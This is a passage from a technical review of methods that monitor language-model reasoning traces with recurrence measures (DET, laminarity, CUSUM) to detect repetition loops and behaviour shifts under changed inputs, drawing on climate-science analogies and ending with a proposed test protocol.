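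The detector's test used greedy decoding, where loops are more common. At a temperature of 0.1, the closest setting with published rates, the model had statement loops in 10% of AIME responses and 45% of LoopBench responses. At those rates, 23% of alarms would be correct on AIME and 69% on LoopBench.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. *Circular Reasoning* responds to an alarm by inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer. On looping traces from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, inserting it early raised the share that finished reasoning within about 4,000 tokens from 80% to 88%. The paper does not report how many of those answers were correct, or how the instruction affects traces that would have reached a good answer without it.

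### Probes and attention-based detectors

*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) looked for loops that had already begun. It split traces into paragraphs and used a separate encoder to turn each paragraph into a vector. A paragraph counted as repetition if its similarity to any earlier paragraph was at least 0.99. This is effectively a recurrence matrix of paragraphs with a very strict threshold, but the rule checks only whether a match exists and ignores diagonal lines.

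Xie and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden state of the paragraph break that follows each paragraph, because running every paragraph through the encoder would be too slow during generation. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% on four test sets with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. This result shows only that repetition leaves a detectable pattern in the hidden states, although the paper describes the models as "self-aware" in such loops.

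When the classifier flagged two paragraphs in a row, the program cut the trace there and prompted the model to finish. The cut alone reduced accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 89.8% to 78.2% at a temperature of 0.6. Adding the prompt restored it to 89.7%. This suggests that a false alarm need not do much harm if the model can continue.

The token savings were largest under greedy decoding. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the average response shrank from 12,974 to 6,027 tokens, and accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At a temperature of 0.6, responses were only 14% shorter and accuracy did not change. Sampling also lets models escape loops. On AIME 2025, only 14% of paragraphs after the detected start of a loop were repeats at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 82% under greedy decoding.

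A later detector uses attention instead of hidden states. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied five models, including Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash. It measured how much of their attention went to the prompt, and how similarly they distributed attention over tokens that appeared in both the prompt and the response. A classifier used these measures and the number of tokens generated so far to sort traces into four groups: direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and loops. Its accuracy averaged 89.8%.

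For questions with a missing premise, the classifier's combined probability of excessive reflection and looping passed 50% after about 450 tokens on average, roughly 4,000 tokens before the text began to repeat. For one type of attack prompt, it passed 50% after only 75 tokens. At that point, the classifier may be recognising an unusual prompt rather than a loop starting to form. The reported times cover only prompts that caused the problem, so they do not show how often the same threshold would raise a false alarm.

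Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the models' attention towards its normal pattern, which reduced the average loop rate from 37.0% to 27.2%. This supports the idea that attention helps sustain loops. They could not test the method on loops that arise without an attack, because these were too rare to collect in large numbers.

Repetition can also serve as a training signal. *Know When to Stop* (2026) trains models to avoid overthinking, using repetition along with signs of hedging, abandoned approaches and self-contradiction. The other signals are useful because a model can waste thousands of tokens without repeating a sentence.

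### A detector based on DET and LAM

A recurrence detector could combine the sentence averages and CUSUM of *Circular Reasoning* with DET and laminarity (LAM) in place of the trained classifier. After each sentence, it would

1. average the sentence's hidden states at one layer and subtract the mean state of ordinary traces
2. compare the result with the previous 99 sentences, using a threshold ε set in advance on ordinary traces from the same model
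3. compute DET and LAM for the latest 100 sentences
4. add up the excess over normal values with CUSUM, and raise an alarm when the total stays above a limit.

This avoids the main computation in the paragraph comparison by Xie and colleagues, because the model has already computed the hidden states. Each new sentence requires computing only 99 more distances.

The window has to be much longer than the one Pham and colleagues used for logic puzzles. The warning times for the 14-billion-parameter model imply about 38 tokens per sentence, so a 150-token window holds only about four sentences. If a loop repeats every four sentences, or about 152 tokens, the window is too short to contain both a state and its repeat. A 100-sentence window can fit cycles of up to 97 sentences if the minimum line length is three.

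DET should not be the only input, because it is unreliable when there are few recurrence points. If three consecutive sentences happen to resemble three earlier ones and nothing else in the window matches, DET is 1, the same as in a perfect loop. Multiplying DET by the recurrence rate fixes this, because the product is the share of all pairs that lie on diagonal lines. That share is 0.06% (6 of 9,900) for the chance match and 19% (1,900 of 9,900) for a five-sentence loop that fills the window.

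LAM would help distinguish loops that repeat one sentence from loops that repeat a group of different sentences, because only the first kind produces vertical lines. Computed on single tokens, LAM would likewise distinguish a string of zeros from a repeating group of digits such as 142857. LAM might also rise before a loop, while DET could remain low, if the model keeps producing similar expressions of doubt in no fixed order.

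To be useful, the detector would have to beat several simpler methods on the same traces and at the same false-alarm rate:

- **Repeated text.** An n-gram count is almost free and needs no access to hidden states. It cannot detect a loop before the wording repeats, so a recurrence detector has to warn earlier or catch rephrased loops.
- **Word counts and length.** *Circular Reasoning* found unusually many words such as "but" and "wait" just before statement loops. Counting them might capture much of the same warning, and so might the length of the trace.
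- **Entropy.** Because next-token entropy collapses at the start of a loop, it is a good test for loops in progress but probably a poor early warning.
- **A trained probe.** A linear classifier can use any direction in the hidden states that separates loops from normal text, but it needs labelled examples of loops from each model. A recurrence detector needs only ordinary traces to set its thresholds, which could be an advantage for a new model that rarely loops.

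The test should include loops in their natural proportion and normal traces that repeat for good reasons, such as solutions to the Tower of Hanoi. In the shortest solution, the smallest disk moves every second turn and always cycles through the three rods in the same direction, so a correct list of moves repeats the same sentence every six moves. A text rule that requires the whole passage to repeat would often not flag this, because the moves of the other disks differ. A hidden-state detector with a loose threshold could treat all the moves as alike and stop the model partway through a correct solution.

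## Detecting behaviour shifts when inputs change

Suppose a developer has recorded the usual range of determinism (DET) and laminarity (LAM) for a model working on English maths problems. A user then sends a legal question in Portuguese, and DET leaves that range. The model may be reasoning differently, or the text may have a different vocabulary and layout. Recurrence measures respond to both, so a monitor built on them needs a way to distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in behaviour.

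### Changed inputs and changed behaviour

If a model's weights and settings stay fixed, the distribution of DET for any one prompt stays fixed too. The average over many prompts can still move, because

mean DET = Σ_k w_k m_k,

where w_k is the share of prompts of type k and m_k is the mean DET for that type. Suppose the mean is 0.3 for algebra and 0.6 for logic puzzles. If puzzles rise from 10% to 50% of all prompts, the overall mean rises from 0.33 to 0.45, although the model handles each type exactly as before.

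An average can also hide a real change. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* describes an experiment that added worked solutions to the prompt and measured how much the hidden states moved. With a complete solution, average movement was close to its level with no solution, even though movement fell among both correct and incorrect answers. The averages were close only because more answers were correct with the complete solution, and correct answers involve more movement.

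Pairs of prompts that require the same solution avoid much of this problem. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses such pairs, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in a task about prices. A model with a systematic method should do equally well on both versions, but such changes lowered accuracy. A fall in accuracy on an equivalent task is better evidence of changed behaviour than a shift in DET.

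An update to the model can also shift its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that shifted models' behavioural tendencies by known amounts. A few hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer hid most of the shift. A test of changed inputs therefore has to keep the model version and the reasoning setting fixed.

### Regime changes in a climate record

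In other fields, analysts use recurrence measures to find regime changes, which are lasting changes in how a system behaves. They compute DET and LAM in sliding windows and look for values outside the normal range. Marwan, Schinkel and Kurths (2013), in *Recurrence Plots 25 years later*, introduced a way to estimate that range from a single recording:

1. Count the diagonal lines of each length in every window.
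2. Pool the lines from all windows.
3. Draw as many lines from the pool as an average window contains, and compute DET from them.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and treat values beyond, say, the top 1% as significant.

The same procedure with vertical lines gives a range for LAM. One test used a simulated random process whose coefficients changed slightly between steps 1,300 and 1,800, which lengthened its typical oscillation period from about 15 steps to about 24. During this change, DET rose from its previous range of 0.25 to 0.30 to above the 99% limit of 0.31, and LAM rose from about 0.3 to about 0.55.

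They then analysed sea surface temperatures in the Arabian Sea over the past 3.3 million years, reconstructed from chemical traces of plankton. They interpolated the record to one value every 2,000 years, used an embedding dimension of 3, fixed the recurrence rate at 7.5% and looked for values outside a 95% range. The table compares their results with climate changes that other research had dated. All dates are in millions of years ago.

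| Known change | Date | DET | LAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern ice sheets expand | 3.0–2.5 | High, 2.9–2.5 | High, 2.75–2.65 |
| Walker circulation (a tropical wind pattern) develops | 1.9–1.5 | High, 1.7–1.4 | High, 1.7–1.5 |
| Climate cycles lengthen from 41,000 to 100,000 years | 1.25–0.7 | Low, 1.25–0.8 | Low, 1.2–0.8 |

The independent dates make this example convincing. DET rose at two of the changes and fell at the other, so a detector has to check for both increases and decreases. Both measures were also unusually low between 2.4 and 2.3 million years ago, a period in which climate researchers had not identified a transition. With a 95% range, about one window in 20 should fall outside the range by chance, so a finding like this needs support from other work. Marwan and colleagues cite one other study that found it.

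A pool of lines from the whole recording includes lines from the changed periods, so a long change widens the normal range and becomes harder to detect. For a language model, an analyst can avoid this by taking the normal range from a separate set of traces.

Westerhold, Marwan and colleagues applied recurrence analysis to 66 million years of climate data in *An astronomically dated record of Earth’s climate and its predictability*. Large blocks in the recurrence plot marked out four climate states. DET dropped about 34 million years ago, as large ice sheets formed on Antarctica. The orbital cycles that drive the climate had stayed much the same, so the drop reflects a change in how the climate responded to them. The analogy to monitoring a language model is weakest on this point, because the model stays the same while its input changes, so a change in DET could come directly from the input.

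### The nearest evidence from language models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether DET or LAM of hidden-state trajectories reveals changed behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The climate results are evidence by analogy, and the existing language-model studies are indirect evidence because they use other measures or other kinds of sequence.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) studied the actions of AI agents, such as searching, editing and running code, instead of hidden states. It used recorded runs to map which actions can follow which. Features computed from these maps predicted failure in new runs with an AUROC of up to 0.94. For SWE-agent, a system that fixes software problems, a monitor given only part of each run tended to rank failing runs above successful ones.

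Cho and colleagues also built a single map from the runs of four language models on the same customer-service tasks, and it could reproduce the action sequences of all four. This suggests that tools and prompts shape these sequences more than the choice of model does, so recurrence in an agent's actions may be weak evidence about the model itself.

For hidden states, the score in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, published in May 2026, combines movement between tokens with movement between layers. If h_t^l is the hidden state for token t at layer l, the score is

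S = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{t=2}^{T} Σ_l W_{t,l} ‖h_t^l − h_{t−1}^l‖,

where the weights W_{t,l} add up to 1 for each token and are largest at the layers where ‖h_t^l − h_t^{l−1}‖ is largest. In reasoning models, correct answers generally had higher scores than incorrect ones. The gap was largest in subjects such as mathematics and physics and much smaller in history and law, although all the questions were multiple-choice. A low score would therefore be a warning in physics but would mean little in history. Gjølbye and colleagues likewise found that their length-corrected results depended on the domain.

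On graduate-level science questions, the score predicted correctness slightly better than trace length in tokens for Qwen3-4B (an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.66), but much worse for gpt-oss-20b (0.60 against 0.77). On a set of maths problems, the score still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B traces of similar length, so it reflects more than length. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions, the score fell steadily while accuracy on those problems rose slightly, so a falling score does not always mean worse performance.

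Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, studied when correct and incorrect solutions separate. They asked versions of Llama 3.1 8B to solve GSM8K maths problems in marked steps, and saved the hidden state just before each marker. In the instruction-tuned version, the last-layer state moved almost the same distance between steps 1 and 2 whether the final answer was correct (170.1) or incorrect (169.8). Between the last step and the answer, it moved 115.0 in correct solutions and 101.6 in incorrect ones.

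Classifiers showed the same pattern. Movement between the first two steps predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.63 across layers, while features from the end of the trace averaged 0.83 and reached 0.87 at the best layer. Balancing solution lengths lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. If recurrence measures behave similarly, a monitor that reads only the opening windows would miss most errors, and averaging over the whole trace would weaken the signal.

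The classifier did not transfer well to other inputs. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on harder maths problems and to 0.64 on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. It fell furthest, to 0.60, on GSM8K problems when the prompt no longer specified a format. Part of that drop may come from using paragraph breaks and similar boundaries in place of step markers. Even so, classifiers that identified how far the solution had progressed were 83% to 93% accurate in free-form answers. It is evidently easier to recognise across formats whether a model is near the end of a solution than whether the solution is right.

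Other work on correctness classifiers suggests the same. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), classifiers trained separately on each kind of data still performed well, so the hidden states still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested models that judge whether programs are correct. When the programming language changed, using only the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict helped, but the advantage was clear for only one of two models.

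### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Other research tries to detect unfamiliar inputs without checking whether the answers are correct. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the path of hidden states across layers. At each layer l, the method averages the hidden states over all output tokens and computes f_l, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the averages for familiar inputs. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a mean, allowing for how much the data normally vary in each direction. The score is the average of |f_l − f_{l−1}| over the layers, so it is high when f_l changes sharply between adjacent layers.

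Llama2-7B was fine-tuned on simple arithmetic word problems, then tested on similar problems from other collections and on more advanced mathematics. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar problems from familiar ones.

| Method | Similar problems | Advanced mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.594 | 0.856 |
| Distance from the mean input vector | 0.603 | 0.759 |
| Distance from the mean output vector | 0.445 | 0.749 |
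| Change in distance across layers | 0.926 | 0.988 |

This is a large improvement, but the comparison does not control for text length. Averages over more tokens vary less, so output length could affect the score.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) showed that length can greatly affect trajectory scores. For spam messages, the AUROC of one score fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the comparison was limited to messages of similar length, while that of a score adapted from Wang and colleagues rose from 0.528 to 0.805. These versions of the scores use only the input, so the results do not show what would happen with generated text. Matching by length also discards data, and one of the spam analyses kept only 30% of the usable messages.

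Saghir found a second problem, which remained after matching. A linear classifier using nine trajectory features recognised hate speech with an AUROC of 0.644. Distance from an ordinary-text reference, computed from the same features, gave 0.444, which means hateful texts tended to be closer to the reference than ordinary texts were. The hateful texts' centre was farther from the reference, but they were clustered more tightly around that centre.

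The same thing could happen with DET. A group's mean squared distance from the reference mean is its variance plus the squared difference between the two means. Suppose ordinary traces have a mean DET of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, while unfamiliar ones have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The mean squared distance is 0.0100 for ordinary traces and 0.0009 + 0.0025 = 0.0034 for unfamiliar ones. An alarm based on this distance would mostly flag ordinary traces, although comparing the full distributions would easily reveal the change.

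Averaging over tokens can also hide differences. If half the tokens' vectors move in one direction and the other half move equally far in the opposite direction, the mean does not change. For this reason, *AP-OOD* (2026) proposes a detector that uses information from individual tokens.

### How a list can raise an alarm

Asking a model for a numbered list can change DET sharply even if its reasoning stays the same. Suppose a model checks ten cases, using 15 tokens for each, and the threshold is fixed so that 1% of state pairs match by chance. If the model writes varied prose, very few of those matches line up in diagonals of three or more points, so DET is close to 0.

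Suppose the prompt asks for a list of ten items, and each item opens with the same four-token template. The items form 90 ordered pairs, and each pair adds a diagonal of four points, for a total of 360. About 220 chance matches remain, so DET is 360/580, or 0.62. LAM hardly changes, because no state resembles several successive states. Real prose also repeats phrases, so the actual jump would probably be smaller, but Jaca and colleagues saw stripes in the recurrence plots of list-like text. A detector that adds up the excess over time, such as CUSUM, would raise an alarm after a few such windows.

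An analyst can measure the effect of layout by rewriting a finished prose trace as a list without changing its content, then running both versions through the model. The text alone determines the hidden states, apart from rounding errors, so the difference in DET between the two versions comes from the layout and the small changes in wording it requires. If DET rises by much more than this difference when the model writes its own list, the model may also be reasoning differently.

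### A test protocol

A direct test would start with reference distributions from about 1,000 ordinary traces, all from one model version and with the same layer, decoding rule, reasoning setting and distance threshold. The analyst would compute DET and LAM in sliding windows and record the recurrence rate, because DET is unreliable when there are few recurrence points.

The limits must account for the number of windows in each trace. *Investigating Mobility in Spatial Biodiversity Models through Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2025) flags a simulation if a recurrence measure lies more than three standard deviations from the mean of many runs. For normally distributed values, this happens by chance 0.27% of the time. With 20 independent windows per trace, however, about 5% of ordinary traces would cross the limit at least once. A better method is to take the highest and lowest window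 values from each ordinary trace and set the limits so that only 1% of those traces cross them. Longer traces have more windows, so each range of lengths needs its own limits.

The next step is to change one property of the input at a time.

| Shift | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A puzzle about houses becomes one about train carriages | Clues, size and answer format |
| Format | Numbered steps replace paragraphs | The problem and its wording |
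| Language | A translation replaces the English prompt | The problem and the layout |
| Difficulty | The clues require more backtracking | Size, topic and layout |

When a text is translated, a 150-token window can cover less of the argument because some languages use more tokens per sentence. Repeating the analysis with sentences as the unit would show whether this affects the results.

The test also needs two controls. The first uses new problems of the ordinary kind to measure the false-alarm rate. The second runs the same prompts with reasoning switched off, which changes the behaviour in a known way but keeps the problems the same. If DET and LAM cannot detect that change in traces of similar length, they are unlikely to detect a subtler one.

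The analyst needs labels that do not come from the recurrence plot to know when the reasoning has changed. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three ways to find a change of strategy within a trace: a strict formal definition, GPT-4o's judgement and a search for cue phrases. The phrase search also flags cues that lead to no new plan, and it would need a new list for each language. *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Shahariar, Shayegani and colleagues) represents a trace as a series of moves among six abstract states. As another check, the analyst could compare how often a model makes each move before and after the input changes.

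The analyst should report results both for all traces and for traces matched by length, along with the share that matching discards.

DET and LAM then have to improve on the simpler measures of trace length, prompt perplexity and distance from the mean hidden state of ordinary traces. A Mahalanobis distance needs more reference traces than the hidden state has coordinates, unless the analyst first reduces the number of coordinates or adds a small constant to the variances, as Saghir does.

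If adding DET and LAM to these baselines helps to identify the changed prompts, the two measures can detect unfamiliar inputs. To show that they detect changed behaviour, the analyst has to test whether, among prompts with the same kind of shift, they separate traces in which the model changed its strategy from traces in which it didn't. The analyst should decide beforehand whether high or low values count as a warning, and keep at least one kind of shift out of the calibration. Otherwise, a measure whose direction reverses between kinds of input could look reliable in the test and fail in use. For example, the distance score in Saghir's study ranked spam as more unusual than ordinary messages, but hate speech as less unusual than ordinary text.
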